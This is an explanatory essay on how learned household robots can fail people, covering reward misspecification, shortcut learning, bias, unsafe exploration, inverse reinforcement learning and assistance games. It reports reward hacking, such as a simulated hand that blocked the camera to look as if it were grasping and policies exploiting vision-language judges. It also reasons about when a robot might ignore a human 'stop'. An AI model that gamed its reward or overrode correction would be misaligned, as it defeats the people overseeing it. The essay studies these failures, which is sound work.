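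If each robot learns on its own, nobody has to wait for a software release, and the recordings could stay in the house. But there may be no point at which anyone tests the result. In FIND, the robot collects experience while a nearby workstation trains the correction network, and the robot keeps switching to the newest version. Fang and colleagues had people assess the robot at regular intervals, but a household wouldn't do that. Engineers would have to build checks into the robot or limit in advance what it can learn, and the manufacturer's legal duties would have to cover behaviour the manufacturer never saw.

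RECAP trains robots centrally. Engineers collect a batch of data, retrain and repeat, starting each time from the same pretrained model because this helps to prevent drift over several rounds. RECAP is also the only one of these methods with a reported use in commercial work; FIND and VLRLA have only had experimental trials. According to Physical Intelligence, a robot trained with RECAP assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory. One company's factory run doesn't establish how robots already on sale get their updates.

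Central retraining doesn't guarantee a test before release either, and RECAP's procedure doesn't include one. Amin and colleagues say they retrain in batches "out of convenience", and they consider it a promising next step to update the model continuously as data comes in. Continuous updating would remove the pause in which somebody could test the new version.

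## Why can a robot that succeeds at its task still act against people's interests?

Someone testing a new version of the tea robot will probably look first at how often the tea arrives. That number can go up while the robot treats people worse. The problem may come from the reward, the program that judges success, misleading patterns or prejudices in the training data, or the practice the robot needs in order to learn. Each of these can affect a robot even if its vocabulary has kept every distinction that matters to people.

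### A cost missing from the reward

Suppose the tea robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and loses 0.01 for every second it takes. The shorter of its two routes to the sofa saves 20 seconds but passes close to people, and on 2% of trips the robot bumps into someone. If a bump subtracts *c* from the reward, the short route's average advantage is

0.01 × 20 − 0.02 × *c* = 0.2 − 0.02*c*.

This is positive whenever *c* is below 10, so the short route earns more reward unless the penalty for a bump is greater than the reward for ten successful deliveries. If the designers forgot about bumps, *c* is 0. If every bump spills the tea and loses the robot its delivery reward, *c* is still only 1. A designer might count a bump as five lost deliveries, which sounds strict, and still get a robot that bumps into somebody about once every five days at ten cups a day. The training has worked perfectly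 in all these cases, because the short route is the best one for that reward.

If the penalty is huge, the robot may not deliver the cup at all. Suppose handing over the cup carries a 0.5% chance of a bump, whichever route the robot takes. With *c* = 300, the average penalty for the handover is 1.5, which is more than the reward for the delivery, so the robot does best by staying on its dock. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible value for *c*, and that value has to cover both brushing against a sleeve and knocking over a frail grandparent. Instead of guessing, designers can try to infer the value from people, or they can limit the rate of bumps during training rather than penalise each one.

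Adding a missing penalty to a robot's reward changes what it learns, at least in simulation. *OopsieVerse* (2026) used a simulator that calculates damage to objects, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the damage. A policy trained from scratch with this penalty put down a plate safely in over 80% of runs. Using the penalty to steer an already trained policy that put cereal boxes on a shelf raised safe completions from 13% to 33%, so about two runs in three still failed or damaged something.

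A simulator can calculate the force of every collision, but a home robot would have to detect from its own sensors that it had hurt someone. A penalty for damage also misses behaviour that violates norms without damaging anything.

### A detector that rewards the wrong outcome

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with rewards based on people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training produces behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

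Vision-language models now often score robots' runs, and they make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) examines scores that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, gave to runs by physical robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, but only 2 to a run in which the robot did open a drawer.

Training can then reinforce behaviour that exploits such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for a nut-assembly task collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way. The paper's own specially trained judge more often gave rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from, which wastes time but doesn't teach the robot to earn reward without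 doing the task.

An engineer who checked the real success rate would notice these failures, because it stays low. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that such a check misses. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer judged each attempt from eight video frames. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the resulting policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row below:

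| Training reward | Middle drawer opened, simulation | Wrong drawer only, simulation | Middle drawer opened, physical arm | Wrong drawer only, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer improved the success rate, but the physical arm now opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed this. The gap between the two rewards on the physical arm was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain. A second reward model had a similar effect in simulation.

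Robometer also passed the other obvious check, whether it can tell success from failure. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure drops to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of the failures, and Robometer must have been right about 91% of the time on the rest (0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%). The perfect score of the judge in Fang and colleagues' FIND system could hide the same weakness if few of the test pictures showed a convincing failure.

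Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy fairly close to the old one. In the ideal case,

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × *e*^(score/β),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose the tea robot hands the cup to the person who asked in 20% of attempts, hands it to the child beside them in 15%, and never arrives in 65%. The detector gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 41%, 25% and 33%. The detector ranked the right outcome highest and the success rate doubled, yet the child now gets hot tea in a quarter of attempts instead of about a seventh. Both outcomes grew because both scored far above the attempts that they replaced.

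The same reasoning suggests checking, before training, whether any harmful outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues report that this check predicted the result in all nine studies where they tried it. They also found a fix, which was to remake each video with every object the instruction didn't name put back where it started, so that opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical arm, and the middle drawer in 18.3%.

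But when a robot works among people, this repair could hide damage. If the tea robot knocked over a lamp on its way to the sofa, the edited video would show the lamp still standing.

### A cue that accompanied the right action

Learning from demonstrations involves no reward, but the policy can still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the recordings come from two homes. In one, with a toddler and a blue rug, the operator always drove slowly. In the other, with no children and a wooden floor, the operator drove at normal speed. A policy that slows down for blue rugs fits these recordings as well as one that slows down for toddlers. In a third home, with a toddler on a wooden floor, the policy that slows down for blue rugs would drive at normal speed.

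Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace it to how large robot datasets are assembled. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings, combines work from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In simulation, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went for a Coke can instead. Picking up the can was a task from a different laboratory's part of the collection.

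They measure the risk by how much an irrelevant feature, such as the rug, reveals about a relevant one, such as the toddler. For two collections of equal size with nothing in common, the measure is

*Ī* = 4 / (*C* + 4).

*Ī* runs from 0, when the rug gives no information about the toddler, to 1, when it gives complete information. *C* is the total variety, in bits, of relevant and irrelevant features within the two collections. If each home has one situation and one floor, *C* is 0 and *Ī* is 1. If each home has four equally common situations and four equally common floors, combined independently, *C* is 8 and *Ī* falls to 1/3.

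Xing and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's π0 on a physical arm. They trained it further on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position and its own object to pick up. When they swapped the camera positions, the robot often went for the object it had been trained to pick up from that view, not the one it was told to pick up, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success on the same swapped tests to 75%. Adding artificial images generated from the other camera position instead raised it to 55%.

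More variety doesn't always help. In one simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success fell to zero when tasks and positions were combined in new ways, because the model could now identify each task from the camera view. A company that records tea-making in one home, towel-folding in another and bed-making in a third could make the same mistake on a larger scale. It would do better to record several tasks in every home, with and without children present.

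A policy can also learn to treat a result of an action as its cause, an error known as causal confusion. Suppose the camera image includes a light on the robot's base that comes on whenever the operator slows down. The policy can learn to slow down when the light is on, because that rule matches nearly every moment of the recordings. But when the robot drives by itself, the light stays off until the robot slows down, so the robot may never slow down.

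Later training on a reward can strengthen a shortcut. In a second task, Luo and colleagues told a simulated arm to put a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position rather than its colour. They tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted beforehand in which one Robometer's mistakes would strengthen this shortcut. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

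### Prejudice in the data

Some patterns in training data are social prejudices. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a robot program that used CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI that had learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. They placed two blocks with photographs of people's faces in front of a simulated arm and gave it commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 62 commands in 1.3 million trials, using photographs of people who had stated their own race and sex.

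The arm put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. With so many trials, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more. Between pairs of groups, they ranged from under one percentage point to nearly 12. When the command said "criminal" rather than "person", the arm chose Black men about 10% more often. It chose women of every group less often for "doctor". No photograph can show that somebody is a criminal, so the right response was to do nothing. The program did nothing in only a third of trials, whereas Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have done nothing in all of them.

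In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested the language-model half of SayCan's score in situations closer to housework than blocks with faces on them. They gave two models a sentence such as "I need help to cook dinner", named two people the robot could ask, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. GPT-3.5 favoured people without disabilities by an average of 67 percentage points, whether or not the disability would affect cooking. When asked how far away a person would like the robot to stand, it chose "far" only for an autistic person. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, chose "far" for Jewish people and atheists.

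In a separate test, four chatbots from December 2023 rated whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable. Each chatbot accepted between one and ten of them. All four accepted moving people's mobility aids out of reach without permission. All four rejected a task explicitly called "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

These tests used only text, not a robot, and the models are now old. Refusals have probably improved a great deal since, judging by Google DeepMind's own 2026 tests. But a robot can still treat people unequally during harmless tasks, for example in how close it brings the tea or whose request it answers first. This kind of bias can arise only if the robot has some information about the person, which it may get from a conversation or a camera.

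Bias can also affect physical safety. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people in images missed children, women and people with darker skin more often than others. A robot with a rule to keep hot tea away from children can't apply it to a child its detector misses. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that bias in modules that track gaze or recognise voices could also make a robot less responsive to some people than to others. This argument relies on results from other fields rather than tests of humanoid robots.

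Learning in the house could add new biases. Hundt and colleagues expect robots that keep learning around people to reproduce and amplify inequalities, though they didn't test this. For example, if complaints lower the tea robot's reward, it could learn to serve the loudest person in the family first and leave a quiet grandmother waiting.

### Harm done while practising

Even with a perfect reward and unbiased data, a robot that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it can't yet predict. Suppose the designers have set the right penalty for bumping someone, but the robot must find out how often the short route leads to a bump. Measuring a 2% risk to within one percentage point takes about 750 trips, so the robot learns to avoid the route only by bumping about 15 people.

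Safeguards can reduce failures during training without eliminating them. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes training a simulated four-legged robot, the Go1, with a separate controller that steps in to prevent falls. The controller had a catch rate of 97%, but the robot still fell about 9,600 times on average during training. These falls did no physical damage because they were simulated, and the researchers leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

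Designers can protect people by having a robot do its riskiest practice in simulation. In *SLAC* (2025), a robot first practises in simulation with penalties for large or abrupt movements, collisions and excessive force, and then learns its tasks in the real world. The researchers could use the same penalties for every task, so designers don't have to foresee everything that could go wrong in each one. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses simple geometric rules to keep a physical robot's practice safe.

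These methods mostly aim to prevent damage to the robot and the things around it. A jolt that doesn't damage the robot's arm can still spill scalding tea on someone's legs, so limits that suit an empty laboratory may be too loose for a living room.

### Hand-written robots fail people too

Robots that follow hand-written rules can also be unsafe or unjust, and the people who wrote the rules may never notice. A planner with a penalty of 0.01 per second and none for bumps will also choose the short route. The planner in the first example ignored any toddler whom nobody had listed. Azeem and colleagues also cite studies in which path-planning programs for delivery and disaster-response robots served some groups worse than others because the programs reproduced existing patterns of segregation in cities.

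Once an engineer adds bumps to a planner's costs, the next plan takes them into account. With a learned policy, a mistake in the reward may be just as easy to see, but correcting it doesn't change the robot's behaviour until engineers retrain it. If the robot has learned to slow down for rugs instead of toddlers, engineers can't find the mistake in a line of code, because it is spread across the network's weights along with everything else the robot can do. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely on shortcuts, but they couldn't identify which ones.

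Because the same weights produce all of the robot's behaviour, correcting one part may alter others. In another simulated study, Luo and colleagues compared the arm's attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had previously opened neither drawer, 302 now opened the middle one, as intended, and 189 opened the wrong one. Targeted corrections can work. Physical Intelligence, for example, trained its robot to stop folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. Changing a line in a planner can have side effects too, but the engineer can run the planner on old problems and see which action model or cost made the difference.

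Engineers can only look for side effects in a retrained network by testing it, and they have to guess where to look. Suppose they add a penalty for bumps and the tea robot starts keeping to the longer route. It may also have learned to stop a little further from the sofa, so that the person has to lean forward and take a full, hot cup at arm's length. The robot's success rate stays the same because the tea still arrives.

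## Can a robot learn what people want from it?

A designer who sets a robot's penalty for bumping into someone has to guess how much people mind. The robot could instead estimate this from people's behaviour. If someone always walks round guests who are talking, even when in a hurry, they probably care more about not interrupting a conversation than about saving a few seconds.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The behaviour can be a full demonstration, a choice between two options or a shove. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum,

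*R* = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where each feature φ is something the robot can measure, such as the height of the cup or its distance from the nearest person. Designers choose the features, and the robot learns the weights θ.

### One push on the arm

Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their old path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence about the reward. In its example, a person pushes an arm because it is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table.

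People don't always act in their own best interest, so researchers usually assume that they choose noisily:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice under θ)

With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time.

Suppose the tea robot is swinging the cup across the coffee table when the person on the sofa pushes the arm down. The robot considers two hypotheses, that this person cares about the cup's height and that they don't, and starts with even odds. After subtracting the effort of pushing, the correction is worth 2 to someone who cares and −1 to someone who doesn't. Leaving the arm alone is worth 0 to both. With β = 1,

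P(push | cares) = *e*² / (*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(push | doesn't care) = *e*⁻¹ / (*e*⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.27

so the probability that the person cares rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second push like the first would raise it to 91%, and a third to 97%. The robot then carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip. Because it has changed its estimate of the reward, and not just its path, it will also carry the cup lower over the next table.

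An exact calculation over every possible reward and path is too slow to run while someone is holding the robot's arm. Losey and colleagues instead slightly adjust the reward's weights after each push, which worked almost as well as the full solution in simulation. In user studies, they started a seven-jointed arm with the wrong reward. Participants corrected the arm partway through the task and preferred it to one that didn't learn.

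It is hard to push such an arm without changing several things at once. Somebody who lowers the cup may also tilt it, and the robot may learn that they like it tilted. The researchers therefore tried updating only the feature most closely related to the push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together, because they may be parts of one correction.

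### The laptop under the cup

Now suppose the person pushed the arm sideways because there was a laptop under the cup, and the arm dropped a little as it moved. The robot has no feature for laptops, and "cares about height" still explains the push better than "doesn't care", so the robot makes the same update as before. Each such push makes it more certain of the wrong reason. After three, it is 97% sure that the person likes the cup low, and on the next trip it carries the tea low over the keyboard. Updating a single feature doesn't help, because the robot can only pick from the features it has.

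Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot works out which of its hypotheses is most likely but doesn't allow for all of them being wrong. They therefore treat β as unknown too. Suppose the person pushes the arm exactly sideways. Under both hypotheses that push is worth −1, because it takes effort and changes nothing that the robot's features measure. Its probability is 0.27 if β = 1 and 0.5 if β = 0. Starting from even odds, three sideways pushes raise the probability of β = 0 to 87%. This suggests that the robot's hypotheses don't explain the person's pushes, so it should learn little from them.

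This check would miss the slanting push, because the hypothesis "cares about height" explains it well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from, and may need much more input to notice the mistake. For example, if the laptop is gone the next day and the person pushes the cup back up, neither hypothesis explains both days well.

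The missing laptop is like the missing `person-in-path` predicate, except that the gap is now in the reward. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers with such gaps in mind. They propose a score for how well the robot's representation φ_R matches the person's, φ_H:

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖*F*ᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R)

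The sum over situations is small if a simple linear transformation *F* can reconstruct what the person pays attention to from what the robot represents. It is larger for a robot without a laptop feature. The last term penalises large representations, because irrelevant features make the robot more likely to learn shortcuts such as slowing down for blue rugs. We cannot observe φ_H directly, so people have to supply labels, comparisons or new features. The review finds that more structured representations match people's better but always require more human effort.

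*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives some evidence that programs learn more safely when they judge similarity as people do. On each of 1,000 turns, programs chose from ten written descriptions of actions and received rewards based on people's moral judgments. The programs differed in which actions they treated as similar, and those that matched people more closely learned faster and chose fewer actions that people considered bad. In the same way, a robot carrying tea that treats tablets as similar to laptops doesn't have to drip on both to learn to avoid both. But the test used text, and a robot would first have to recognise the tablet.

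### Comparisons, and what users gain

People can also teach a robot by comparing two recordings of it at work. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability that someone prefers delivery *A* to delivery *B* is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*R*_A − *R*_B))),

and training adjusts the estimated reward until it predicts people's answers. This takes less skill than steering an arm. However, people can only judge what they see, which is how the simulated hand that merely appeared to grasp an object earned its reward.

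Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether users benefit when a machine learns their priorities. In a video game, 24 students searched 40 sites, some with gunmen inside. At each site, a program recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds but prevented injury. One version of the program learned from each player's choices how they weighed health against time, and adopted those weights. Average trust in this version was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for a version that kept its own weights. Players followed its advice at about 36 sites, compared with 28 for the other version. Their game scores were also somewhat higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

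The benefit also depended on the information the program started with. The same team's *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports two experiments with 54 people in total. When the program began with a good estimate based on earlier players, adapting to the individual improved neither trust nor performance. A company with data from many homes might therefore gain little from adapting its robots to each household's ordinary preferences. Adapting is more likely to help where households differ a lot, as they may over how close a robot should come to a guest.

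### A game in which only one player knows the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a problem even when the robot correctly infers what a person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches somebody in the morning and could learn that they want coffee. The robot should then want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself. Watching is also an inefficient way to learn, because somebody making coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

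They therefore define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, as a game with two players, a human H and a robot R:

*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

- *S* is the set of states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) is the probability of each next state.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward.
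- *P*₀ is the probability of each starting state and each θ.
- γ makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human knows θ. The human and the robot see each other's actions and receive the same reward, so both do better if the human teaches the robot θ and the robot learns it, even though there is no separate reward for teaching or learning.

A small example from the paper shows why an expert demonstration can be a bad lesson. A person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes only that the person prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, for a total value of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the person likes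 both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

The best strategies for both players depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for θ, which makes the calculation much simpler. But it assumes that the players can agree on their strategies before they start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", since nobody can program the human.

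*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the ideal human with a noisy one who considers what the robot will infer. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, this human and a robot that expected to be taught cooked the right meal 97% of the time at β = 5, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). At β = 1, where the human made many mistakes, the rates were only 29% and 24%. All the humans were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. Real people could also follow a different convention. If a person thinks that pressing a blue button will get them the red cup, a robot that assumes the opposite will keep bringing the wrong one.

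### Why an uncertain robot has a reason to ask

Suppose the tea robot is about to deliver tea to a person who may have fallen asleep. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the delivery is welcome, worth 1 to the person, and a 40% chance that it is unwelcome, worth −2. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and staying away is worth 0. If the robot pauses at the door and lets the person wave it in or away, the average is 0.6, because the unwelcome deliveries don't happen. Even if the delay lowers this average by 0.1, pausing is still the best option.

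In general, if *U* is what an action is worth to the person, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of letting somebody who knows *U* decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to accept correction. If a person raises a hand to stop it, that is evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise, so a robot that ignored the signal would expect to do worse.

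The argument depends on the robot being unsure. Once it is certain of *U*, the two sides are equal, and any disadvantage to asking makes going ahead the better choice. A missing feature can make the robot certain when it shouldn't be. After three pushes, it was 97% sure that the person wanted the cup low, so it had little reason to ask, even though asking would have saved the laptop.

It also depends on the person being right. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the delivery is welcome, so going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If the person gives the wrong signal with probability *q*, deferring to them is worth 0.95 − 1.05*q*, which is better only when *q* is below about 10%. If the robot thinks the person makes more mistakes than that, it should ignore them. Bhat and colleagues describe simulations by Milli and others with the same implication, in which the best robot obeyed only the orders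 that were right for the person. This is worrying because the robot could be wrong when it ignores an owner who shouts "stop".

Finally, the argument covers only robots that choose actions by a calculation like this one. A vision-language-action model trained to imitate people doesn't necessarily estimate how unsure it is about what they want. It may stop when told because the people in its training data did, but the mathematics of CIRL doesn't guarantee that it will.

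### From four recipes to a building site

Most early assistance games had only a handful of possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰. Working with a simulated person on plans that were new to it, the assistant built about 27% of the goal structure and did better than one trained with a carefully tuned standard method. A misplaced block in Minecraft does no harm, but a physical robot's mistakes could, and the robot would have to infer the plan from noisy camera images.

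Two papers from July 2026 address the amount of computation needed. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over the robot's changing beliefs is still too slow to do while the robot is working. The paper gives strategies that are fast enough, and that are exact for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For example, a robot can learn which mug someone wants by asking once, but it would need weeks to learn how much a family minds interruptions.

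*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and both learn. Its efficient algorithms can approach 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, though the problem may be much easier in a particular household.

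### What a shoplifter teaches

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) responded to suggestions by Stuart Russell and others that IRL could teach machines to behave ethically. They raised a different kind of objection, about what can be learned from behaviour at all.

The people a robot learns from may behave badly. In one example, a shop sells a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to a customer, who can either buy it or steal it. A thief who gets caught loses 100, and a customer loses 0.1 for each step spent in the shop. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, stealing yields 60 − 100*p* on average and buying yields 60 − 30 = 30, ignoring the small loss for time. Stealing is therefore better whenever *p* is below about 0.3, and at *p* = 0.1 it yields 50. An ordinary reinforcement learner will learn to steal, and so will a robot that learns by watching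 it. Under the noisy-choice model, an occasional theft can be explained as a mistake, but a consistent habit of stealing is treated as a preference.

Even good demonstrators leave gaps, because the learner can't choose which situations it observes and may never see the right response to a rare one. Arnold and colleagues argue that norms are meant to fill these gaps, since nobody should have to try stabbing a person, or watch it happen, to learn that it is forbidden.

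Another part of the critique is a proof that the usual kind of reward can't express some norms. Suppose two people in the tea robot's household want tea every evening, and fairness requires the robot to alternate who gets the first cup. The right action depends on whom the robot served first yesterday, but the scene looks the same every evening. For any reward that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, there is an optimal rule that always picks the same action in the same state. That rule serves the same person first every evening and breaks the norm half the time. Tossing a coin also breaks it half the time on average. A reward that scored both choices equally would permit taking turns but not require it.

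People also judge an action by things that a recording of it doesn't show. Arnold and colleagues name the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms that apply, and counterfactuals, meaning what the agent would have done in different circumstances. One person may respond to somebody in pain by calling a nurse, while another rushes over to hold their hand. Their movements have little in common, but both people are following the same norm. Conversely, a robot that waits for guests to finish talking looks just like one that has lost its way, but only the waiting robot would have driven on if the hallway had been empty.

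Their last complaint is that a learned reward doesn't explain the robot's behaviour. If a guest asks the tea robot why it pushed past, the truthful answer may be that pushing past resembles what it saw people do. That answer gives the guest no reason to accept or dispute, and the owner no particular belief to correct.

### How far the replies go

The history problem has the clearest reply, which the critics themselves consider. If the state includes who had the first cup yesterday, an ordinary reward can express taking turns. But somebody has to know which parts of the past matter. Storing the entire past would cover every norm, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and couldn't generalise from one evening to the next. Arnold and colleagues conclude that deciding which histories to separate and which to merge has to happen outside IRL. Newer robots that remember earlier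 attempts can use the past, and people can compare recordings that span several evenings. A robot could therefore learn such a norm, but it might not, because a judge who sees one evening at a time still can't tell whose turn it was.

When people set a bad example, designers can ask them what they approve of as well as having the robot watch what they do. Many people who cut between guests would still choose the more polite robot if they were shown recordings of both. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) also helps, because it lets people teach the robot deliberately. But it offers no protection if a person really wants the robot to steal, because the robot's only objective in CIRL is to maximise that person's reward, and stealing would do so.

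A weighted sum of named features partly answers the demand for reasons. An engineer can see that the robot gives a high weight to keeping the cup low, and can change that weight. The weights show what the robot is trading off, and might have revealed the mistake in the laptop case. But a guest wouldn't recognise them as a justification, and a reward stored in a large neural network provides even less of one. The critics propose retaining learning but confining it within explicit norms.

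The replies to the critique support a narrower use of inverse reinforcement learning. It is a reasonable way to learn preferences, such as how warm someone likes their tea or how much they mind waiting. The critique is stronger against the idea that a robot can learn what is permissible just by watching people.

### Instructions for a robot that can climb ladders

Even an honest, careful user can mislead a robot if they are wrong about what it can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. But the user has also explained how to make the tea, by fetching the ladder, climbing it and taking the good leaves from the top. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

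The robot can't follow the plan, but it can work out what the user expected the plan to achieve. It runs the plan in a model of what the user *believes* about the robot. If *G* is the stated goal and *E* is the set of facts that would hold at the end, the true goal *G*\* satisfies

*G* ⊆ *G*\* ⊆ *E*.

Here *E* includes "the tea is made with good leaves" but also "the robot has used the ladder". If the robot can bring about everything in *E* another way, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether the user minds if it doesn't use the ladder. It uses a version of the noisy-choice model to decide what to ask. Climbing a ladder is a lot of trouble for an ordinary cup of tea, so the extra steps suggest that the good leaves matter.

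In the tea example, the program asked 4.2 questions on average and at most eight, which is a lot for such a simple task. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but in small block-stacking problems it asked nearly as many as a program that checked every fact. No users took part. Mechergui and Sreedharan created the user's mistaken beliefs by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's own action models, and they gave the robot full access to the altered models. A real robot would have to guess what its user believes. The method also assumes that the robot and the user share the same list of facts, so the robot could not ask about a laptop if it had no predicate for one.

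Mistaken beliefs could distort the other methods in this section too. Suppose the person on the sofa pushes the arm away because they think the gripper is slipping, though it is holding the cup firmly. The robot may conclude that they dislike having the cup nearby. The push made sense given the person's belief, but the noisy-choice model assumes they know what the robot knows.

### Whose wishes count?

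CIRL includes only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing aims only as a possible extension. In a home, almost everything a robot does affects several people. Suppose that taking the hallway to deliver hot tea is worth 1 to the robot's user on the sofa and −0.4 to each of two guests whom the robot interrupts. A robot that serves only its user takes the hallway. One that adds everybody's rewards also takes it, for a total of 0.2, but would wait if there were a third guest. One that prioritises whoever would be worst off waits in either case. More data about these people's preferences wouldn't settle which robot is right.

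Adding different people's rewards also requires a common unit, which the robot can't get from their behaviour. The noisy-choice formula contains only the product β × reward, so someone who cares twice as much as another person but chooses half as consistently behaves exactly the same way. The robot can learn how one person ranks hot tea against interruptions, but it can't learn from choices alone whether the guests mind interruptions more than the user does. If it went by how strongly people objected instead, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

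The people who teach the robot most will also shape it most, so an owner who corrects it every day will have more influence than a guest who may see it only once. Bhat and colleagues add that a person's values may not be the best ones for the job, even when only that person and the robot are involved. The toddler on the playroom floor can't compare recordings, and may push the arm just to see it move, so an adult has to decide how much the child's safety counts. If safety is only a weighted term in the reward, the reward for bringing enough hot tea can outweigh it. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs an explicit rule.

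## Can fixed limits be placed on a robot whose behaviour is learned?

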